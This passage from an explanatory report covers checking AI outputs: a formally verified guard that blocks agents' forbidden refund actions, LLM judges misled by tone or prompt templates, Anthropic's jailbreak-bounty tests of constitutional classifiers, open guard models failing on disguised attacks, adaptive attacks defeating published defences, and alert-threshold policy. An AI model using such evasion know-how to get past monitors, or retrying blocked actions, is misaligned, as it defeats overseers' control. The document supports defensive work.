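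Some rules depend on earlier events. If the payment system is slow, an agent might send a valid 40 euro refund twice before the first one appears in the record. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by logging each approved action before it runs. It can also require that the customer has confirmed a particular action, and it ignores any model output stating that the customer has done so.

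The researchers wrote the policy in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that the software approves only actions the written policy allows. The guarantee holds if the system reads the records accurately and every action that matters passes through it, but the guarantee does not cover mistakes in the policy itself.

In customer-service tests with five small and medium-sized Qwen models, unguarded agents took at least 33 forbidden actions, and guarded agents took none. The guarded agents completed 70.9 percent of tasks when the system reported which rule they had broken, compared with 72.7 percent for unguarded agents. This difference could be due to chance.

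The system interfered much more with ordinary tasks in a second set of tests, in which attackers tried to misuse the agents. It cut the success of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but it also cut success on ordinary tasks from 53.1 to 12.5 percent, probably because the researchers had allowed the guarded agents only to read data. The agents did as well as before on ordinary tasks that required no changes to data.

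When a check itself breaks down, Reddy and colleagues' system lets the action go ahead, while Sankar and colleagues' system blocks it. For refunds, blocking is safer, though honest customers would have to wait whenever the order database was unavailable.

Sankar and colleagues also built a program that looks for a permitted action close to the blocked one. It found one for 88 of 252 actions blocked because of a wrong value, usually within a few milliseconds. For the damaged order, such a program might suggest 40 euros, the most the rule allows, even though the customer may be owed only 15 euros for one broken item.

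### A second model as judge

A shop can't tell from an order record whether a reply is rude or promises something it does not offer. To check, it can give the reply and the shop's rules to a second language model and ask whether the reply breaks them. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, the second model flagged 6.5 percent of conversations even when their system had blocked every forbidden action. Some of these conversations probably broke rules that the researchers had not put into code, and others may have been flagged by mistake.

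Judges do well on easy cases and much worse on hard ones. *OSGuard* (2026) tests models that judge whether an agent's next action on a computer is safe. It reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. For unsafe actions, F1 combines the share that the judge flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A Gemini model got a perfect score of 1 on ordinary actions, but no model scored above 0.48 when the task came with extra safety constraints.

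The text being judged can also mislead the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) introduced an automated test for this problem. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) summarises the results for 15 attacks on 12 models. Changing only the judge's prompt template altered its resistance by up to 40 percentage points. One attack on a commercial judging service from Alibaba raised average scores from about 1.5 to more than 6. Judges were easier to mislead about translations than about mathematics.

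A study cited in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that an apologetic tone alone can shift a judge's preferences by up to 98 percent. Judges also tend to be overconfident, especially when they face attacks or replies from unfamiliar models. Sending only low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer would therefore miss some of the worst mistakes.

The shop can limit the damage by letting the judge hold replies but not release any that failed a record check. Someone who fools the judge could then get at most the 40 euros that the refund rule allows.

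### Scoring text as the model writes it

Chat services usually display a reply as the model writes it, so a judge that needs the complete text would make users wait. An output classifier, a model trained to recognise forbidden content, can instead score the text after every token. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the classifier that the AI company Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

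After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the service stops the reply. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the estimates at the ends of the first four sentences are 0.01, 0.04, 0.35 and 0.72. The service stops the reply by the end of the fourth sentence, but the user has already received the first three. A lower threshold would stop this reply earlier but also interrupt more of the harmless replies.

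Training has to allow for the fact that the service can't take back a decision to stop. If *s*ₜ is the classifier's raw estimate after token *t*, the training uses

*p*ₜ = (1 − *ω*) · *s*ₜ + *ω* · max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

The weight *ω* starts at 0 and rises to 1 over the first three quarters of training. At first the classifier learns from each estimate separately, which keeps training stable. Later, one high estimate counts against the rest of the text, as it would when the classifier is in use.

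The training examples come from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted topics. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for instance, while acquiring restricted chemicals is not. A language model writes examples of both kinds, and other programs translate and rephrase them. To cover a new topic, the company can change the list and generate new examples.

### Anthropic's tests in 2025

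A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards should block. Sharma and colleagues were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. They tested two versions of their system in different ways.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | About 183 active participants, for an estimated 4,720 hours | A fixed set of attacks that the classifiers had not been trained on |
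| Result | No report answered all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model | Attack success fell from 86% to under 5% |
| Refusals on real traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

The test was demanding because participants could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, knew how the system was built and received some feedback on their attempts. But the prototype refused too many requests to be usable as a product. The later version was practical, adding 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model, but the same human attackers did not test it. The 2025 results therefore do not show that a usable system withstood thousands of hours of attack.

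On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded 14 percent of the time against the model's ordinary safety training. A classifier on the input reduced this to 2 percent, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5 percent.

The programme also revealed a software error outside the classifiers that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had raised an alarm. An operator should therefore test whether the output stops after an alarm, as well as whether the classifier raises one.

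### The 2026 successor

The first output classifier checked only the model's reply, but some replies are recognisably harmful only alongside the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this classifier with an exchange classifier, which checks the question and reply together. This worked better but required 50 percent more compute, so they looked for ways to run it less often.

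The final system first applies a probe, a simple weighted sum of the activations that the main model has already computed. The probe adds almost no computation, and it can be oversensitive because an alarm only sends the exchange to a larger classifier. About 5.5 percent of traffic reaches the larger classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the larger classifier.

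The table compares the four systems Anthropic tested. An attack counts as a high-risk flaw if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The compute figures are relative to the older design.

| System | High-risk flaws found | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
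| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost saving is large and clear, but the improvement in security is less certain because testing found only one flaw. If the final system were only as strong as the older design, 198,000 attempts would turn up about four flaws on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time. The attackers, questions and protected models also differed between tests.

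Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent of requests, so most of the drop did not come from the new architecture. Still, one refusal in 2,000 requests is low enough for everyday use, and some of those refusals were presumably justified.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants in the reward programme also found none for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools. The final system may have similar weaknesses that its testers missed.

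All these classifiers cover a narrow set of weapons topics. They would let the 400 euro refund through, because its text contains nothing dangerous.

### Guard models that anyone can download

A guard model is a classifier for unsafe prompts and replies. Several companies publish theirs, so operators don't have to build their own. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on 5,000 exchanges with language models, including replies from models whose safety training had been disabled. The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for some of these guard models.

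| Guard model | Size (billion parameters) | Prompts | Final replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 | 88.3 | 86.1 |
| PolyGuard | 8 | 91.2 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 | 88.4 | 83.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 | 87.0 | 81.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 66.5 | 62.9 |

About 45 percent of the final replies were unsafe, so a guard that flagged every reply would have scored about 62, nearly as high as Llama Guard 4. All of that guard's errors would have been false alarms, while Llama Guard 4 mostly erred by missing unsafe text.

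The best guard for replies, YuFeng-XGuard, missed 10.6 percent of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 14.8 percent of safe ones. That false positive rate is far above Anthropic's refusal rate, but the test contained many deliberately difficult cases, while Anthropic measured refusals on everyday traffic. The test's labels came from a majority vote of three language models, with people settling some cases, so a few of the guards' verdicts counted as errors may have been right.

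A guard's average score can hide serious weaknesses against particular types of attack. On the hardest of ten attack types, YuFeng-XGuard's score for replies fell to 35.2 and PolyGuard's to 29.9. Guards that explain their verdicts were also poor at identifying the offending words, so a person reviewing an alarm would often have to read the whole reply.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on prompts rather than replies. Qwen3Guard did best overall, but its accuracy was 91.0 percent on published test prompts and 33.8 percent on 145 prompts that were mostly new disguised attacks. Young suspects that the guards had seen many of the published prompts in training, but the new prompts may also have been harder. Either way, a high score on a public test is weak evidence that a guard will recognise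 new attacks.

Two of the guard models sometimes answered a harmful request instead of judging it. A guard's verdict is also language model output, so its format needs checking too. Software should accept only the expected verdicts, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and hold the reply if the guard returns anything else.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The guard model tests and Anthropic's automated test in 2025 used fixed sets of attacks, so their results may not hold against attacks adapted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, although the original papers for most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

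The refund rule is less exposed to this problem because its result depends only on an amount and an order record. Rewording a message cannot get a 400 euro refund past a 40 euro limit. An attacker would have to change the record, find a way to get money paid out without triggering the rule, or settle for a false claim of 40 euros or less.

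## Output validation policies: thresholds, responses and published rules

An output validation policy is an operator's written rules for checking a model's outputs and acting on the results. Without one, each programmer who connects software to the model decides alone what to do about a missing score or a failed signature. The policy has to say which outputs to check, which tests to run, when a test raises an alert, what happens to an output that fails, who reviews it, and when to test the checks again. For the shop that buys fraud scores, it might look like this:

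| Matter | The shop's rule |
|---|---|
| Outputs covered | Every fraud score that decides whether an order ships |
| Tests | The score is present, in range and consistent with the label; the provider's signature is valid; for orders over $200, a second provider's score is similar |
| Threshold | Hold a $900 order if the chance of an attack is above 0.7 percent |
| On failure | Take the payment, but keep the parcel in the warehouse for up to four hours |
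| Review | A named fraud analyst decides; changing a threshold takes two people |
| Retesting | Every three months, and whenever the provider changes its model |

Some of these tests, such as signature checks, need no threshold because a signature is either valid or not, but comparing two scores requires one. The 0.7 percent threshold follows from how rare attacks are and what each kind of mistake costs the shop, though it may look far too low.

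### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a service makes a million predictions, and attackers have manipulated 100 of them. A detector that catches 90 percent of manipulated predictions flags 90 of these. If its false positive rate is 1 percent, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 unmanipulated predictions, so only 0.9 percent of its alerts are correct. With a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and 47 percent of its alerts would be correct.

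In general, if *p* is the share of predictions under attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate,

share of alerts that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Improving the detection rate hardly changes the result, because a detector that caught all 100 attacks would still raise 9,999 false alarms. The false positive rate also determines the workload. If an analyst spends five minutes on each alert, the first detector creates about 840 hours of work and the second about 16.

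Some detectors described earlier would do much worse. Feature squeezing, at its error rates on everyday photographs, would raise about 83,000 false alarms in this example while finding 86 attacks.

An operator can raise the share of alerts that are real by running a sensitive test only where attacks are more common. If one in a hundred large orders from new accounts is an attack, about 48 percent of the alerts on those orders are real when the detector has a 1 percent false positive rate. The operator can also send every alert to a second check. If that check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, 81 real alerts and about 100 false ones remain. In practice, checks are seldom independent, because an unusual but legitimate order may trigger both.

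Attackers can also create false alarms. MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report*, a 2025 guide to assessing the security of AI systems, describes attackers who flood a system with junk data so that analysts waste time on false detections. For example, a thief could send a few hundred strange but harmless orders before the fraudulent one. MITRE suggests watching for sudden increases in such traffic.

### Setting the threshold from costs

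Holding an output makes sense if the loss it is likely to prevent is greater than the likely cost of bothering an honest customer. Let *q* be the chance that this output is an attack, *M* the cost of missing an attack and *F* the cost of a false alarm. The shop should hold the order if *qM* is greater than (1 − *q*)*F*, which is the same as

*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm costs the shop $6 in staff time and cancelled orders, the threshold is 6/906, or about 0.7 percent, for the $900 camera and 13 percent for a $40 order. A single threshold for all orders would be too strict for cheap goods or too lax for expensive ones. The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every attack, so the threshold should be higher if they often miss attacks.

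A detector can be worth running even if 99 percent of its alerts are false. Holding all 10,089 flagged orders would save the shop 90 cameras, worth $81,000, and the false alarms would cost about $60,000 at $6 each. If each false alarm cost $10, the shop would lose money.

Most detectors produce a score, so the operator can choose what score triggers an alert. The next table gives the total loss per million orders, including missed attacks and false alarms, for three settings of one imaginary detector. There are again 100 attacks, and a false alarm costs $6.

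| Setting | Detection rate | False positive rate | Loss if a miss costs $90 | If it costs $900 | If it costs $9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | 0% | $9,000 | $90,000 | $900,000 |
| Strict | 50% | 0.01% | $5,100 | $45,600 | $450,600 |
| Medium | 75% | 0.1% | $8,200 | $28,500 | $231,000 |
| Sensitive | 90% | 1% | $60,900 | $69,000 | $150,000 |

The strict setting is best for cheap goods, the medium one for cameras and the sensitive one for the most expensive orders. With cheap goods, the sensitive setting costs nearly seven times as much as having no detector.

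These calculations are only as accurate as the detection rate, which should come from tests by attackers who know about the check. Suppose a camera shop's detector has a 1 percent false positive rate but catches only 2 percent of attacks, as one detector did against Carlini and Wagner's best adaptive attack. The shop would lose about $148,000 with the detector and $90,000 without it.

The harm from a false alarm is also easy to underestimate, because much of it falls on other people. A merchant who wrongly refuses a customer's card notices the cancelled sale but not the customer's embarrassment.

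### Five responses to an alert

OWASP advises operators to decide in advance how to respond to each kind of alert, based on the certainty of the detection, the suspected attack type and the potential harm. The five main responses differ in what they reveal to an attacker and in whether they suit a service that must answer immediately.

| Response | What an attacker learns | Effect on an honest customer | Possible if the answer can't wait? |
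|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Immediately, that this input failed | Loses the service | Yes |
| Hold for a person | The decision, but only after a delay | Waits | Only if the action can wait |
| Fall back to a safer rule | Little, if the rule's answers look like the model's | Gets a cruder decision | Yes |
| Slow the account | That the service has noticed something | Waits on every request | Rarely |
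| Answer normally and log | Nothing about the check, but gets the model's answer | None | Yes |

Blocking stops the harm immediately, but a visible rejection helps an attacker find queries that the service will accept. The OARS attack by Feng and colleagues depended on such rejections. A vaguer error message would not have stopped it, because the attacker only needed to know whether the service had rejected a query.

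A fraud service can partly hide its detector by returning the ordinary "fraud" label whenever the detector raises an alert. The thief then can't tell whether the model or the detector flagged the order. But the thief can still search for an order that passes both, and honest customers whom the detector flags by mistake will look like fraudsters in the shop's records.

Holding an output for human review slows the attacker's feedback. A search that needs 1,500 answers becomes impractical if each takes an hour. At a checkout, where the buyer expects an answer within seconds, the shop can accept the payment immediately and delay only the parcel. The same approach works wherever the harmful action comes later than the answer, but not for instant transfers or downloads, which the seller can't easily take back.

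When the model's output is suspect or missing, the system can immediately apply a safer rule instead. For example, the shop could ask the buyer to confirm the payment with the bank whenever the fraud score fails a check. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US government's catalogue of security controls, covers this approach in two entries. SI-17 requires an organisation to list possible failures and a fail-safe procedure for each. SI-22 requires an alternative source of information for essential functions, though that source may be less accurate than the main one.

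As with abstentions, a lenient fallback would give a thief a reason to trigger it. The fallback rule has to be at least as hard for a thief to get past as the model is, which usually makes it less convenient for everyone else.

Slowing an account, like any rate limit, does little against a search that needs few queries. OWASP also warns that rate limits may not suit real-time fraud detection, emergency dispatch, or security monitoring that must examine all traffic. There, the provider may be able to leave rate limiting to its customers. For instance, a shop could limit how often one card or device can try to pay, without slowing other buyers.

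Answering normally and logging the alert reveals nothing about the check. OWASP considers logging alone appropriate when the detection is uncertain or the harm negligible. If the harm is larger, someone has to act on the log in time to prevent it. The shop could let a suspicious series of small orders go through, then cancel the expensive one that follows. Until then, the thief receives real answers from the model and can use them to improve the attack.

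OWASP also lists adding noise to the output as a way to disturb a possible attack. This is hard to justify when attackers are rare and the detector raises many false alarms. In the first example, the service would deliberately give worse answers to 9,999 honest customers to confuse 90 attackers.

When an AI agent can act by itself, blocking one output may not be enough, since it may try again. OWASP recommends stopping the agent with methods that do not depend on its cooperation, such as revoking its credentials. For the assistant that proposed a 400 euro refund, this would mean removing its access to the payment system while a person investigates.

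### Reviewing alerts and retesting the checks

A reviewer who sees a hundred false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss them all. NIST similarly notes that if developers ignore a large share of the findings from a tool that scans code for flaws, treating them as false positives, there may be a problem with the tool or with how they are using it. An operator can watch for reviewers dismissing alerts out of habit by recording how often they overrule the detector and how long they spend on each alert.

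OWASP recommends that an alert include the time, the suspected type of attack, its severity, the request and response, and suggested next steps. The log should also include the reviewer's decision and reasons. Those records later help the operator adjust the threshold.

The policy also has to divide the work between the customer and the provider of an outside AI service. MITRE says that they typically share responsibility for each security control, and that the customer needs to establish exactly which parts each of them handles. MITRE also lists separation of duties among its controls against insiders. The shop applies this control by requiring two people to approve a new threshold, since one dishonest employee could otherwise raise the threshold until nothing triggered an alert.

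Reviewing alerts reveals false positives but not missed attacks. In the first example, ten missed attacks are among the 989,911 predictions that the detector did not flag. A random sample of a thousand of these would have about a 1 percent chance of including any. Fraud reports from customers will reveal some wrong scores, but not whether anyone manipulated them. A better way to estimate the detection rate is to send the service known attacks, marked so that no goods ship, and count how many the detector flags.

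Confirming a very low false positive rate takes many honest cases. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* honest cases, its true rate is below 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. To support a claimed rate of 0.01 percent, an operator needs about 30,000 honest cases with no false alarms. The main tests of NeuroTrace used 200 clean images for each attack. Even a perfect result on 200 images would have shown only that the rate was probably below 1.5 percent, or up to 15,000 false alarms per million honest predictions.

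Each new model version needs a new test, because a score of 0.08 may not indicate the same risk as it did in the previous version. OWASP recommends logging new model versions and changes to the detectors, and adding newly discovered attacks to the tests after an incident. The tests should also include attacks designed for the current detector, because AI agents can now attempt such attacks for a few dollars each.

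### Which published rules are binding

Operators can draw on several published lists of requirements, but none gives error rates. The main US source is the NIST catalogue, whose control SI-15 covers outputs. NIST is also preparing an overlay, a selection of controls from the catalogue adapted to predictive AI. RAND, a US policy research organisation, has published tables of security controls for AI products, including two for output validation. MITRE's SAFE-AI report provides questions for security assessors. In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems.

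| Rule | Who has to follow it | Test of outputs | Required performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-15 in NIST's catalogue | US federal agencies, where they have selected it | Output matches "expected content", by any method | None |
| NIST's overlay for predictive AI | Nobody | None yet | None |
| RAND's controls | Nobody | Fixed code checks the output | None |
| MITRE's SAFE-AI | Nobody | Comparison with answers prepared by people, to find poisoned data | None |
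| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | None | An "appropriate" level, with no figure |

Private companies can still become bound by the voluntary rules if they agree to them in a contract.

### Control SI-15 and the NIST overlays

Under SI-15, "Information Output Filtering", an organisation checks that the output of programs it selects is "consistent with the expected content". NIST says the control focuses on detecting content that should not be there, preventing its display and alerting monitoring tools. NIST's example is SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a database command in a form and gets back records the program was not meant to show.

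SI-15 fits some AI outputs well. It would cover a chatbot reply that contained another customer's address, or a fraud score of 1.08. But a score of 0.08 for a thief's order is the kind of content the shop expects, so an organisation could comply with SI-15 and still accept every manipulated prediction that is in the proper format. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-15 Mappings* connects the control to conventional attacks, such as remote access to a computer and smuggling data out over an unusual channel.

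Even federal agencies may not have to apply SI-15. NIST publishes three security baselines for the federal government, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. The baselines for the control catalogue's current revision don't include SI-15, so an agency that wants it has to add it. The previous revision's baselines apparently left it out too. STIG Viewer's *Information Output Filtering* lists SI-15 in that revision with the priority code P0, which means that no baseline includes the control, according to a draft of the revision, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*.

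The overlay could add AI-specific detail to SI-15. In its January 2026 draft outline, NIST proposes to explain how each control applies to predictive AI, recommend values for the parts that organisations normally fill in themselves, and link each control to particular attacks. The outline does this for only a few sample controls. It lists SI-15 and SI-17 (fail-safe procedures) as further candidates, but NIST has not yet written guidance for either. SI-22 (alternative sources of information) is not on the list.

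The planned overlay's two example uses are predicting when machines will need maintenance and screening job applicants' CVs. CV screening is closer to the problems described here, because applicants write their own CVs and may try to manipulate the result.

Progress has been slower than planned. NIST intended to publish a full draft for comment by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. When NIST updated the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 20 October 2026, the page still listed the January outline as the latest overlay text.

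That update also renamed the project from "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" (COSAiS) to "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems" (COSIS). The name changed because of an executive order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order, reproduced in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, defines the new term by reference to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence and does not require changes to older documents. The January outline therefore keeps its old name, and readers may need to search for both. The "SI" in SI-15 is older and unrelated, and stands for "System and Information Integrity", the family of controls to which SI-15 belongs.

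The finished overlays will not bind private companies. NIST says organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them.

### Controls from RAND and MITRE

RAND lists two controls under "Output validation and constraints". For the first, developers define the model's role and limits, and make it ignore attempts to change its core instructions. This is useful for a language model, but it helps prevent bad outputs rather than check for them. For the second, developers specify the output format, ask for detailed reasoning and citations, and validate the output with deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. The shop's refund rule is an example of this kind of validation.

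RAND says the second control helps against output integrity attacks, in which someone changes a finished answer. But code that checks the format would accept a fraud score that an attacker had changed from 0.82 to 0.08. RAND's separate control on tamper-evident logs addresses that problem more directly.

RAND includes the heading in its table for products that a company offers to outsiders, but not in its table for internal products. The internal table includes monitoring for unusual outputs, checks for leaked information and tamper-evident logs. But an internal tool that approves invoices can lose a company as much money as a public one, so the company has good reason to apply the controls under this heading to internal products too.

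MITRE's report lists 100 controls from the NIST catalogue that security plans for AI systems should include. The list omits SI-15, on output filtering, and the assessors' questions skip from SI-11, on error messages, to SI-16, on memory protection. An assessor who used only these questions would therefore not ask about output filtering by name. Elsewhere, the report does advise organisations to restrict the data that an AI system may return, which is one kind of content check.

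MITRE relies on three other controls against evasion, covering unusual account activity, unsanctioned information and input validation. It admits that carefully crafted input is difficult to prevent. For altered documents, which can mislead software that extracts their contents, it suggests human review or spot checks, either of which would in effect check whether the output is plausible. NIST's proposal to include SI-15 in the overlay would add the control by name, but its content is still missing.

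Most of MITRE's expected answers contain blanks. For example, the expected answer on how the organisation evaluates a model's robustness against attacks is that it does so regularly "by [methods]". In the more specific answer on poisoned data, the organisation prepares a set of test cases with correct answers from people, compares the model's answers with them, and investigates the differences. That answer includes no pass mark, and the test would miss a backdoor unless one of the cases contained the trigger.

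### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use. Where appropriate, a system must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, and inputs designed to make the model err. Systems that keep learning after release must also limit the risk that their own biased outputs distort later training.

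The article does not specifically require output validation, so a provider could argue that a robust model and good access controls are enough. It also sets no minimum accuracy or attack detection rate. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use, and the European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail. The stated accuracy may be the most useful part for customers, although accuracy measured on inputs that haven't been manipulated is a poor guide to performance under attack.

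The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants and judging whether a person is creditworthy, but the creditworthiness entry excludes detecting financial fraud. Article 15 will therefore probably apply to a bank's personal-loan model but not to the shop's fraud-scoring service.

Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

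The same delay affects the Act's record-keeping rules. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and other articles require companies to keep those logs for at least six months. OWASP expects companies to need records for several years, and also cites DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. A shop deciding how long to keep fraud scores would also have to consider how long customers can dispute a payment. Privacy law may limit how long it can keep the personal data in those records.
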